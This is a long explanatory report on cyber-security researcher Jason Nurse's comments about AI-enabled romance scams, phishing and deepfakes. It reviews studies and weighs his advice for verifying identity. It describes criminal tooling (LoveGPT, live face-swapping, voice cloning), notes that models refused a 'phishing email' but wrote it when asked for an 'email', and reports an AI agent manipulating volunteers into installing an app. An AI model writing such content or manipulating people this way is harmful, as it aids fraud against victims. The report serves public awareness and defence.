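# Jason R. C. Nurse on deepfakes and AI-enabled social engineering

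## Who Jason Nurse is and where he has spoken about AI scams

Jason R. C. Nurse teaches and researches cyber security at the University of Kent in England, where he is a Reader, the British rank just below full professor. He studies the human side of security, including why people fall for fraudulent messages and how cyber attacks affect the staff of the organisations they hit. Journalists often ask him about online scams, and since 2023 some of their questions have been about criminals' use of artificial intelligence. Most of his answers are short, such as a few sentences in a trade article, a television interview, or a comment his university published for Valentine's Day.

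### The terms

Social engineering means manipulating a person, rather than attacking a machine, to get money, information or access. For example, a scammer might ring a bank's customer, claim to be from the fraud team and persuade the customer to read out a passcode. In a Microsoft podcast, the company's security researcher Crane Hassold discusses why nearly every cyber attack still starts this way.

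Phishing is social engineering in which a criminal sends a message while posing as a trusted sender, such as a delivery firm or an employer, and asks the reader to click a link, open a file or pay a bill. In spear phishing, the criminal tailors the message to one target. A romance scam usually takes longer because the criminal has to feign a relationship before asking for money, personal details or intimate images.

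A large language model, or language model for short, is an AI system that writes text and holds conversations. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on one, on 30 November 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *One Year of ChatGPT* (2023) identified criminals' use of language models for social engineering as a particular concern.

A deepfake is video, an image or audio made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. A well-known example is the 2022 video in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Voice cloning produces audio deepfakes by using a recording of a person's voice to create synthetic speech that sounds like them. In Route Fifty's *AI scam calls imitating familiar voices are a growing problem*, the computer scientist Oliver Buckley explained that someone trains an algorithm on recordings of the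 target, which may already be on social media, then types text for the computer to read aloud in the target's voice.

### Nurse's research and posts

Nurse took a double major in computer science and accounting and started out as an auditor, as he told Eleanor Dallaway in *Five Minutes With*, an interview for the trade site Assured. He decided that auditing was the wrong path and moved into technology. While researching business security for his doctorate, he noticed that the field favoured technical questions and neglected people. He earned that doctorate at the University of Warwick, according to *Jason RC Nurse*, a short biography from King's College London. The University of Kent's staff profile, *Jason Nurse*, lists his later posts as Research Fellow in Psychology at Warwick and Senior Researcher in Cyber Security at Oxford, before he joined Kent in 2018.

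He belongs to Kent's School of Computing and its Institute of Cyber Security for Society. He is also an Associate Fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and has published reports with RUSI on ransomware and cyber insurance.

Those two subjects take up a good part of his output, which totals 161 items in the University of Kent's *Items where Author, Editor or other role is "Nurse, Jason"*. A smaller group of papers bears on scams. In 2015 he, Maria Bada and Angela Sasse asked why security awareness campaigns fail to change behaviour. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, he published a study with Cristian Iuga and Arnau Erola on what makes people susceptible to phishing, and another with Richard Everett and Erola on what makes automated text convincing. With Lukas Halgas and Ioannis Agrafiotis he used neural networks to detect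 phishing (2020), and with Keenan Jones and Shujun Li he used AI text generators to deceive software that tries to identify a text's author (2022). So Nurse had worked on machine-written deception well before reporters began asking him about it. None of these papers deals with cloned voices or faked video.

His other post was, and may still be, at CybSafe, a British company. He joined to lead its science and research team, according to the University of Kent's *Dr. Jason Nurse joins CybSafe to lead Science and Research team*, and held the post by October 2023. In 2020, CybSafe was an industrial partner in his research project on the risks of working from home, according to a University of Kent news page. The company sells human risk management, which Silicon Republic describes as reducing security risk by measuring and changing what people do, not only by training them. As Director of Science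 and Research, Nurse led the behavioural scientists responsible for grounding the product in evidence, according to his 2024 speaker's biography for IMPACT, CybSafe's own conference.

A company that sells human risk management stands to gain if employers come to fear AI-written phishing and conclude that their existing training cannot cope with it. A warning from its research director may still be right, but the company's interest is a reason to look for support from people who do not sell the remedy. Nurse has been willing to question the term "human risk management" in front of the company's own audience. According to its outline, his 2025 talk at IMPACT addressed whether human risk management was a real change or a way to resell old training under a new name.

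It is unclear whether Nurse still holds his directorship at CybSafe. He may well have left, but neither he nor the company seems to have announced it. The latest datable source that gives him the post is Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews*, from July 2025. His personal website still lists it too, but the news there stops in June 2025. When the University of Kent reported his television appearances in February 2026, it named only his Kent roles, which proves little because universities have reason to promote their own posts. The university's *Kent Diamonds*, a staff profile that appears to date from 2026, is stronger evidence because Nurse introduces himself there in his own words and mentions RUSI as well as Kent, but not CybSafe.

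### His comments on AI and scams, by date

The earliest item is an October 2023 podcast episode from Infosecurity Magazine, *Combatting Phishing in the Era of AI and Deepfakes*. It marked the twentieth anniversary of the annual Cybersecurity Awareness Month campaign. The episode covered how attackers use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) and how awareness training should change in response. The two academic guests were Nurse, whose part begins about 28 minutes in, and Constantinos Patsakis of the University of Piraeus. The magazine introduced Nurse by both his CybSafe and Kent posts.

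On 30 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, the technology site TechFinitive asked several security specialists what the system had meant for their field. *ChatGPT is a year old today* (2023) quotes a few sentences from Nurse on phishing and on employees who type confidential data into AI tools. He spoke as CybSafe's director, and the article presents his comments alongside figures from the company's research.

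The University of Kent's press office published two Valentine's Day comments from Nurse on AI in romance scams. Each consists of a few paragraphs in his words and a list of safety tips. Neither gives a year, so their dates have to be inferred from what they mention.

Olivia Miller's *Cyber expert tips for safe online dating this Valentine's Day* looks like the earlier of the two. It mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from February 2023 at the earliest. February 2024 is more likely, because Nurse's own list of media work for 2023 includes nothing like it. Grace Shore Banks's *Valentine's Day cyber scammers, not just out to steal your heart* repeats much of Miller's text word for word, adds two tips, and cites a fraud in which a fake Brad Pitt took €830,000 from a victim. That case made the news in January 2025, so this piece dates from February 2025 or February 2026.

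Dallaway's interview with Nurse appeared in Assured on 4 June 2024. It is mainly about security training and Nurse's career. AI comes up when Dallaway asks what the field's biggest unsolved problem is, and Nurse talks about AI-supported attacks in general rather than scams.

On his website, Nurse lists himself as an expert contributor to "5 signs you're being catfished like on ITV's *Fake*", which Yahoo News published in May 2025. Catfishing means drawing someone into an online relationship under a false identity, and *Fake* is a television drama. The website entry gives only the article's title and his credit, so it doesn't show whether he discussed AI.

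The Computer Weekly interview is the longest printed piece in the series. The news aggregator Cyber Tzar logged its publication on 21 July 2025. Most of the interview is about designing secure systems around the people who use them. A closing part covers AI, mainly the risks of careless use at work. Scams come up briefly, in a remark about which AI models will write a phishing email on request.

Marco Ciappelli interviewed Nurse on video at Infosecurity Europe, a trade fair in London, probably in the same summer. Let's Play Index lists the interview as *Understanding Cybersecurity Behavior*. Its subtitle mentions social engineering and "shadow AI", which means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The listing shows no date, but Nurse spoke at the fair in June 2025.

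The most recent item is an ITV News interview with Nurse on 12 February 2026, for a Valentine's Day report on the scale of romance scams and how AI helps make them convincing. The University of Kent's *iCSS researcher appeared on BBC and iTV news* (2026) quotes a short passage from the interview and summarises his advice. He had also appeared on BBC Breakfast on 13 January, but to discuss people using smart glasses to film women covertly, which is a matter of privacy and abuse rather than scams.

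Nurse tends to speak in different capacities on different subjects. Outlets covering AI in the workplace identified him with CybSafe, either alone or together with the University of Kent. The university presented him as one of its researchers when he spoke about romance scams. The commercial interest is therefore relevant mostly to what he has told employers, and much less to his advice to people who date online.

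Nurse's other appearances covered related topics, but not AI scams themselves. He contributed to a TechRadar Pro article on workers who share secrets with AI tools (August 2023) and a Raconteur article on AI worms, malicious programs that spread through AI systems (May 2024). In July 2024 he gave a talk on the promise and peril of generative AI at a science forum for young people in London. He has also commented on more conventional scams, discussing fraudulent QR codes on BBC Radio Kent in February 2023 and contributing to ITV News coverage of fake QR codes and Black Friday scams in late 2024.

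### What the record lacks

Nurse has published no long statement on AI-enabled scams. His comments on them are short answers to other people's questions, and editors chose which sentences to print or broadcast. If an answer lacks a qualification, Nurse may have left it out or an editor may have cut it.

The gap is widest on deepfakes. Only the podcast has the word in its title, and its accompanying page names the speakers and the topic but quotes neither guest. In his printed comments, Nurse mentions deepfakes only in one tip, which appears in both Valentine's Day texts, and he never mentions voice cloning. His views on language models are easier to document.

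Nurse's two lists of his public work also leave gaps in the dates. *Talks/Media*, which is described there as a selection, ends in December 2023, and the news on his website's front page runs from April 2024 to June 2025. For the first three months of 2024 and the period since the summer of 2025, the only evidence comes from the outlets and the university. No comment by him on AI scams after February 2026 has been found, though a local radio interview could easily have left no record.

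He has not written about deepfakes for The Conversation either, the website where academics explain their subjects to general readers. Nurse lists three articles he wrote for the site, on how technology companies target advertising (2019), the risks of working from home (2020) and police surveillance of Black Lives Matter protests (2020). His later list adds none. The Conversation did run an article on AI scam calls in July 2023, the one Route Fifty republished, which is easy to attribute to Nurse by mistake. Buckley, then an associate professor at the University of East Anglia, wrote it alone. He and Nurse have written several papers together, on subjects including insider threats, biometrics and chatbots, but this article's account of cloned voices and its advice to call a relative back are Buckley's.

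## What language models add to phishing and romance scams, and how new that is

Nurse gave his fullest account of an AI-enabled scam in the two Valentine's Day comments that Miller and Shore Banks published for Kent. A criminal sets up a dating profile for someone who does not exist and uses a system like ChatGPT to hold the conversation. The victim believes they have met a partner, but the profile is run by "a scammer pulling the strings of an AI system". The supposed partner then nudges the victim into oversharing. The criminal can use personal details for fraud or identity theft, and intimate photos for sextortion, which means threatening to publish them unless the victim pays. Nurse also lists financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as harms.

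In comments to ITV News that the University of Kent quotes, Nurse said criminals choose dating sites because intimacy can grow very quickly there, on a "pathway from zero to 100". His explanation is about dating rather than AI. Strangers on a dating site are expected to ask personal questions and compliment each other, so a scammer who does both doesn't stand out.

### LoveGPT and the fake Brad Pitt

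Each Kent comment gives one real case. In the earlier one, it is LoveGPT, a program that the security company Avast discovered and named. Nurse's description of it, with a fake profile and "authentic-sounding conversations", closely follows Avast's announcement, which Security Boulevard reprinted in October 2023 as *Your next online dating match might actually be ChatGPT*. That timing supports dating his comment to February 2024.

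Avast's technical analysis describes a tool that was at least ten years old and that its author, who was probably Vietnamese, had kept extending. The program creates fake accounts in bulk, gets past the tests dating sites use to keep out automated visitors, obtains phone numbers to verify the accounts and hides where its traffic comes from. It also copies real users' photos and profile texts into a large database. The version Avast analyzed worked with 13 platforms, including the three Nurse names (Tinder, Bumble and Plenty of Fish).

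LoveGPT's developer added ChatGPT late, around 30 March 2023, and wanted it to write profiles, send first messages, answer the inbox and ask matches for their phone numbers. Avast thought some of these functions were still a proof of concept and probably did not fully work. It thought the tool was mainly for making profiles and harvesting data, and it described no victim who had lost money. LoveGPT is therefore better evidence for the fake profiles and data gathering in Nurse's account than for a courtship run by AI.

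In the later comment, Nurse replaces LoveGPT with the €830,000 fraud by what he calls "an AI Brad Pitt". The victim, a French interior designer known as Anne, told her story on the television channel TF1 on 12 January 2025. In *The "Love Scammers" have already caused millions of euros to be lost*, the Belgian Police date the fraud from February 2023 to June 2024 and say the scammer posed in turn as Pitt, his mother and his doctor.

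David Mouriquand reported the case for Euronews in *Viral scam*. A scammer posing as Pitt's mother wrote to Anne first, and then messages came from a supposed Pitt, who declared his love and proposed marriage. Anne then had to pay customs charges on luxury gifts, reportedly €9,000 for one handbag. Finally, she received AI-generated pictures of Pitt in hospital, supposedly with kidney cancer, and was told that his divorce had frozen his bank accounts. She sent around €800,000 to an account in Turkey. She realised it was a scam when the press showed the real Pitt with his partner.

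Nurse has the sum right, but the phrase "AI Brad Pitt" suggests more than the reports establish, which is that the scammers used AI-made images. Mouriquand describes messages from an "AI imitation" of the actor but gives no evidence that a language model wrote them, and the fraud began only about three months after ChatGPT's release. According to nss magazine's *What does Brad Pitt have to do with a €800.000 scam?*, the first contact came after Anne installed Instagram to share holiday photos, not through a dating site. The customs charge and the hospital bill are old pretexts, and the documented use of AI was to make images that supported them. Scammers have long used stolen photographs, but those could not have shown Pitt being treated for a cancer he did not have.

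### What a scam costs with and without AI

A language model can cut a scammer's costs by writing fluently in languages the scammer does not speak, working a target's personal details into messages, and keeping many conversations going at once. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), including the security expert Bruce Schneier, quantified some of these savings in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*.

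They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person was randomly assigned one of four kinds of phishing email:

- **Control:** an ordinary spam message, edited until email filters let it through.
- **Human expert:** an invitation to join a research project with few places left, apparently from a researcher at a leading university.
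- **Fully automated:** an email from an AI tool that searched the web for the recipient, compiled a profile and wrote a message to fit it.
- **AI with human help:** the same process, except that the researchers could correct the profile or the text.

The team counted how many people clicked the link, then estimated what each method would earn a criminal per hour. The profit figures below are based on US wages and the middle of three estimates of how often a click leads to money.

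| Kind of email | Clicked | Human time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 12% | 15 min | –$33.10 |
| Human expert | 54% | 30 min | –$31.10 |
| Fully automated | 54% | 1 min | $65.70 |
| AI with human help | 56% | 4 min 24 s | $7.40 |

In the cost model, the expected revenue from an email is the sum a successful phish brings in ($136), multiplied by the chance of a click and by the chance that a click leads to money (2.35% in the middle estimate). That comes to about $1.72 for a fully automated email and $1.73 for an expert's. But the expert's email takes half an hour of work, worth about $17 at US wages, while the automated one takes a minute and about five cents in fees, four of them for the AI. On these figures, AI is no more persuasive than a skilled person, but it is far cheaper.

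The profit estimates are less certain than the click rates. Nobody has good figures for how often a click on a phishing link leads to a loss, so Heiding and colleagues used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. At their lowest rate, 0.6%, even fully automated phishing loses money at US wages. They estimate that building such a tool costs $16,120. A criminal whose time is worth the global average wage would have to target 2,832 people to recover that cost at the highest conversion rate, and 45,860 at the lowest.

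The finding that AI matched human experts is also uncertain. Each group had only about 25 people, and a formatting error altered the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those 11, 72% clicked, which implies a rate of about 38% for the other 13. Participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person. The gap between personalised AI emails and generic spam is too wide for these problems to explain.

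Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that newer ones have long surpassed. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when asked for an "email". The researchers point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent.

### Who holds the conversation

The cost model leaves out the work a criminal does after the victim clicks, which is most of the work in a romance scam. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied how criminal groups divide this work in romance baiting, where scammers build a relationship over weeks or months and then steer the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

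In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and kept up the conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI, reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had it translate their own drafts or change the tone, for example to that of an upper-class professional. A few groups were testing setups in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once.

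No insider described a relationship that AI ran from start to finish. The insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. Senior staff took over when it was time to take the money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of preparation.

A study by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) reached a similar conclusion. According to Decision Marketing's *Love hurts*, it found that AI helps fraudsters create personas and translate and improve their scripts, and that AI-written introductions greatly reduce the time needed to approach targets. Human scammers still have to guide the output and correct its inconsistencies. This fits Nurse's image of a scammer pulling the strings, provided the scammer stays involved throughout. For the period these two studies cover, it is more accurate to picture a worker using ChatGPT in another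 window than a chatbot courting victims by itself.

Models may already be capable of more than criminals use them for. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, both of whom they believed were human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added typos and delays. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

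However, the human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and they and the AI recommended different apps. The trial shows that a model can keep up a friendship for a week and then use it to get a favour, but not that a model would beat a professional scammer.

The cost argument for human labour is also weakening. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested AI agents on romance scams in a simulated online environment. The leading models' safety features held up, and very small models were not capable enough. Mid-sized open-source models, which anyone can download and run, could do the job for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. They were far from reliable, but at that price a criminal can afford many failures. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that only 21 of 190 runs reached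 an email asking for a bank transfer, all of them with open-source models.

### Evidence from real attacks in 2026

The closest match to Nurse's account came to light in September 2026. According to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, the AI company Anthropic reported that scammers had used AI to build fake dating apps as well as the profiles on them. More than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. The report's figure doesn't show how many of those people paid, but it does show criminals using AI personas on a scale that LoveGPT's half-finished functions did not.

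The evidence on phishing is less specific. Jisc's *Cyber security alert*, an undated notice from the body that provides digital services to British universities, describes a persistent campaign against education and research institutions in Britain and abroad. The attackers used AI-driven infrastructure and automation instead of fixed, manual scripts, and Jisc's response team was helping many affected institutions. The alert doesn't mention the wording of the emails, so it is evidence that AI helps attackers work at scale rather than write more persuasively.

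Nurse also said in a later comment that "these type of scams" have increased significantly over the last few years. If he meant romance scams in general, the figures support the claim. KSL reports that losses rose 38% in a year. In Britain, SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) cites Lloyds Banking Group figures showing that reports rose 24% in the year to August 2026, and 59% among customers aged 18 to 24. If he meant scams that use AI, these figures can't confirm it because they don't count such cases separately. Wrotham Parish Council's *Stay alert* (2026), a notice on the £102 million that British victims lost in 2025, says only that investigators are seeing more AI-generated images.

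### How new Nurse thinks the threat is

Both Kent comments say we have "now entered an era" in which criminals use systems like ChatGPT for romance scams. Since they appeared at least a year apart, the "now" can't refer to a particular turning point. The later version adds Gemini and Grok to the list of systems, changes the example, and mentions victims who paid thousands of pounds or travelled hundreds of miles to meet someone. The new example is more dramatic but is weaker evidence about language models than the one it replaced.

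Nurse went further in June 2024, when he told Dallaway that the advance of AI was cyber security's "most significant unsolved problem". He gave general reasons and no example, saying that AI makes attacks more complex and harder to detect, and that defenders are always trying to catch up. Research on scams can't settle whether AI is a more significant problem than every other in the field. On scams alone, his claim went further than the evidence then available. The insiders' accounts of daily ChatGPT use date from late 2024 onwards, and in March 2025 CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* still described criminals' use of AI as being at an early stage, though accelerating substantially.

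The fraud researcher Cassandra Cross gave an earlier warning in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. In a news release from her Australian university, QUT (2022), she said deepfakes would expose people looking for love to an "entirely new level of risk". Nurse seems to see AI as a new tool for exploiting old human weaknesses. The ones he describes, trust, haste and the wish for intimacy, would make a dating site attractive to criminals even without language models, and his explanation to ITV News does not depend on AI.

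AI may merely scale up old frauds, and much of the evidence points that way. LoveGPT had been running for years before its author added ChatGPT, the scam compounds gave the model to workers who already had scripts, and the automated emails in the phishing experiment did about as well as an expert's.

The media scholar Lana Swartz agrees with that reading but thinks it is incomplete. In UVA Today's *Q&A*, she says that AI automates the old mass scams and also makes once-elite techniques widely available. Attacks tailored to one person used to need a team of researchers, so criminals saved them for targets such as chief executives. Criminals can now use such attacks on ordinary people.

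The cost figures from Heiding and colleagues support Swartz on phishing. When an expert had to spend half an hour on each email, a target worth $136 was unprofitable at US wages. With AI the same target can be profitable, so people whom spear phishers used to ignore have reason to expect targeted emails. The evidence lacks a count of how many such emails criminals send.

Her argument applies less well to romance scams. These scams always targeted ordinary people and gave them personal attention, because poorly paid or trafficked workers supplied it. A language model mostly makes that attention cheaper. It widens the pool of victims mainly through translation. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to court people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

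## Cloned voices, faked video and Nurse's advice on checking identity

In both Valentine's Day comments, Nurse warns that criminals can fake a video call, "so even this isn't clear proof" of who someone is. He adds that there is "no way (yet)" to tell for certain whether an AI system is behind a profile. Neither Miller nor Shore Banks printed any evidence for these points.

Nurse doesn't seem to have commented publicly on voice cloning, unless he did so in the 2023 podcast from Infosecurity Magazine.

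### How voice cloning and live face-swapping work

A voice-cloning system has two main parts, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). An encoder turns a recording into a numerical description of the speaker's voice. A decoder then applies that description to typed text or to a recording of someone else talking.

Cloning a voice can require only three seconds of audio, according to Age UK's *AI scams*. Researchers have generally used more, up to about four minutes per speaker, with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month.

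To fake a live video call, a criminal sits in front of a webcam while software replaces their face, frame by frame, with someone else's. The false face copies the criminal's movements, so the criminal can nod, smile and answer questions as that person. A virtual camera, a program that other software treats as an ordinary webcam, feeds the altered picture into the call. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough to do this. One of the two tools they tested works from reference photos. The other needs a model trained on the impersonated person's face, but anyone can download ready-made models of public figures.

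A scammer on a dating site has an easier job than one who impersonates a relative, because the victim has never met the person in the profile. The faked face only has to match the photos.

### How well people recognise the fakes

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 604 listeners in two groups. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with only 11% for two different people with similar voices. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They identified 61% of the clones but mistook a third of the real voices for fakes.

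Listeners did worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The 50 participants labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and stray noises from both sets of recordings, which may have taken away some useful clues.

By December 2025 the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu thought voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold", according to the headline of Lyu's *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025). *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one speaker. A listener is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to answer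 "same" for a genuine voice as for a clone, which makes recognising a voice very weak evidence of who is speaking.

Parents might do better with their own child's voice. The listener did not identify the speaker in 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, and earlier research they cite found that people recognise familiar voices much more accurately than they match unfamiliar ones. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases.

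Listeners in these experiments were also calm and knew they were taking a test. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, came a little closer to a real scam by using the opening lines of fraudulent calls, such as a warning from a bank. Their 22 participants correctly told human from AI voices only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Many relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. The sample was tiny and the voices were generic, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would cope with a clone of a relative's voice.

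Results for video depend heavily on the kind of fake. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent AI video generators to make five-second silent clips of a person speaking. Viewers identified 52.6% of them as fake, compared with 70–75% for two other collections that contain more face-swaps and altered talking heads. Fake live calls use face-swapping, but estimates of how often people detect it differ. In a survey of 1,000 British adults that the market research firm Kantar ran for Veriff (2026), only 41% recognised face-swaps as fake and 27% recognised AI-generated video, as SecurityBrief UK reported. Veriff sells identity checks, so it benefits from low scores. Neither the survey nor the other tests put people in a live call.

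In March 2026 the consumer group Which? (2026) showed 514 British adults three clips each from a pool of two real and two fake videos that had circulated on social media. It reported that 70% failed to classify all three correctly. This was better than chance, since someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The full breakdown implies that about 64% of viewers' individual judgements were right. With only four videos in the pool, a different choice of clips could have changed the result a lot.

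Experts using software also struggled to identify fake videos. Which? sent eight to a team at Kingston University, whose tools conclusively identified three as fake. A second expert examined three videos that the Kingston team had classed as real and judged all three to be fake.

People used to test live calls by asking the other person to put a hand in front of their face. Francesco Cavalli of the detection company Sensity used to recommend this, but he told Murphy-Robledo, in *AI can now clone any voice in the UK*, that newer models don't break when the person touches their face. Firc and colleagues' measurements support him. Given one real and one face-swapped recording, their detection software picked out the fake 91% of the time when the person kept still. With a hand over part of the face, that fell to 84% for the face-swapping tool that works from photos, which they had set up to keep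 hands visible. Head turns still helped the software a little, but the study had only six participants and tested a detector rather than human viewers.

A refusal can still be a useful warning. Tech Times UK's *Three-Finger Test Exposes Possible AI Deepfake During Video Call With Crypto Scammer* (2026) describes how the YouTuber Jim Browning asked a man who offered to recover lost cryptocurrency to hold three fingers in front of his face. The man refused several times and left the call. That gave Browning good reason to distrust him, though it didn't prove that the face was fake.

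Nurse's warning about video calls therefore holds up well, though his "(yet)" may be too hopeful. Several of the best detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did well on older kinds of fakes but performed close to chance on the new videos.

### What each of Nurse's tips can stop

Nurse wrote his tips for people who meet strangers online. The earlier comment lists five tips, and the later one adds advice to slow down and consult a friend or relative.

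Nurse tells daters not to share private photos, their home address, their date of birth or financial information. This deprives criminals of material for identity theft and blackmail, but it does less against deepfakes. Criminals can fabricate intimate images from ordinary social media photos, according to a factsheet by Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams, which is part of Britain's National Trading Standards. Hiding one's voice is even harder. People would have to remove recordings from friends' and relatives' accounts as well as their own, and their employers may have put recordings online too, according to *Why the next call from your family could be a deepfake scammer*, a BBC Science Focus interview with Oliver Buckley.

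Meeting in a public place is the strongest identity check on the list, because a face-swap works only on a screen. A scammer using one has to refuse to meet or keep making excuses. The check fails if the victim believes the excuses and pays before meeting. Even a meeting confirms only that the person looks like their photos, and they could still be lying about their name, job or intentions.

A reverse image search looks for other copies of a photo online, so it can expose a scammer who has stolen someone's pictures. But Nurse points out that AI can create new photos, which have no other copies to find. A match under another name is therefore strong evidence of fraud, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the photo is genuine. Training may help people recognise AI-made photos. The University of Southampton (2026) reported that its course raised people's accuracy at spotting AI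 faces from below chance to above chance. However, brief training did not improve listeners' ability to tell AI voices from real ones in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*.

Nurse also advises caution until the other person's identity is verified. This is sensible because nobody can reliably spot an AI behind a profile, but it doesn't explain how to check. Because video calls can't serve as proof, meeting in person is the only method he offers that can verify a stranger. Until then, the victim has to stay wary, possibly for months, of someone who seems kind and attentive.

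Nurse recommends caution about any request for money, vouchers or gifts "regardless of how believable the reason may be". People can follow this advice without having to spot a fake, so it protects against romance scammers whether a person or a machine writes the messages. It is weaker against criminals who want photos, or who present the payment as an investment in the victim's own name. Age UK is stricter and says never to send money to someone you haven't met in person.

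The advice to "put the brakes on" is aimed at scams that depend on haste, as many do. More than half of British victims paid within 30 minutes, according to Udinmwen's *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily* (2026). But a scammer who spends weeks courting a victim may never seem to rush them.

A friend or relative can help. They probably can't recognise a fake face any better than the victim can, but they aren't in love and may find a story about frozen bank accounts less plausible. Scammers know this and often demand secrecy. Shame can also keep victims from showing anyone their messages.

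### Passwords, call-backs and judging the request

All these tips suit checking a stranger's identity. When a criminal poses as someone the victim already knows, the victim has the real person's phone number and a shared past with that person, which someone dating a stranger lacks.

Someone who receives a suspicious call can hang up and contact the real person through a phone number or other route that the caller did not supply. Relatives can also agree on a family password that a criminal would not know. Kent Police's *Increasing us of Voice Cloning to commit Fraud*, an alert that also appears on the University of Kent's website, recommends asking for the password first and calling back if that fails.

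Calling back and using a password can both fail. Trend Micro warns in *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) about calling back through a relative's social media account, because a scammer who has hijacked the account can answer in the cloned voice. Criminals can also sometimes keep a line open after the victim hangs up, so Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams suggest using a different phone if possible. A password is no use if someone has posted it online or forgets it in a panic. Neither method can confirm the identity of a new match on a dating site, because the number or password would come from the person being checked.

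Another approach is to ignore who is calling and judge what they want. Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams advise, "However real it looks or sounds, judge the request." They list the real warning signs as urgency, secrecy, pressure not to check, and requests for money, details, codes or images. Nurse's tip on money follows the same logic, but much of his list is about finding out who the other person is. Judging the request will not become outdated as fakes improve. It works best for requests a genuine caller would never make, such as asking a bank customer to move money to a "safe account". It works less well within a family, where a relative in real trouble might also need money quickly.

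### An example: an urgent call from a son

In a hypothetical example that does not come from Nurse, a woman answers a call from an unknown number and hears her son crying. He says he has caused a car accident, his phone is broken and a lawyer needs £3,000 within half an hour. He begs her not to tell his father.

Three of Nurse's tips can't help her now, because there is no photo to search, she can't arrange a meeting in time, and the criminal already has a recording of her son's voice. The other four still apply. She can be wary of the request for money however believable the story is, resist being rushed, refuse to treat the voice as proof, and ring the boy's father despite the plea for secrecy.

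Those four tips may stop her from paying straight away, but three of them won't help her find out whether her son is in trouble. If she thinks there is even a small chance that he is, she has a strong reason to pay. Only the call to his father might give her the answer, if the father knows where their son is.

She can check through a separate channel by hanging up and ringing the number she has saved for her son. She should try it even though the caller said his phone was broken, because that story discourages her from checking. If her son picks up and is safe, she knows the call was a scam. If he doesn't pick up, she can try his partner, his flatmate or his workplace, and ask for the family password if the caller rings again. A wrong answer would not prove fraud, since a frightened son might forget the word, but she should not send money until someone has reached him another way.

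Murphy-Robledo reports that a woman in Manitoba, Canada, used the same check after a puzzling call from someone who sounded like her son. She hung up and rang her son, waking him. He had not called her, although she told CBC News that it was "definitely my son's voice".

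## What Nurse advises organisations to do

Nurse told Dallaway that the biggest misconception about cyber security is that people are the "weakest link". He said this unfairly treats staff as liabilities, when employers are responsible for giving them the knowledge, motivation and working environment to act safely. He advises employers to provide tools that make the secure choice easy, such as single sign-on, which lets an employee reach many systems with one login and so leaves fewer passwords to reuse or give away. He also wants employers to avoid a culture of blame and fear.

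In his 2025 interview with Computer Weekly, Nurse said he rarely hears experts call users stupid any more. If staff find a way around a security measure, he looks for the fault in its design. He wants designers to involve users throughout development, because a product can be so secure that people struggle to use it and resort to workarounds. He also thinks AI companies should build safeguards into their models instead of leaving users to manage the risk.

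Nurse told Dallaway that good training is "the bare minimum" and that most people neither need nor want more of it. He said they need guidance at the right moment, and he recommends nudges, small prompts that remind staff to stay alert. He also told Silicon Republic that busy people have many priorities above security and that ticking the box for basic training won't protect a company from attack.

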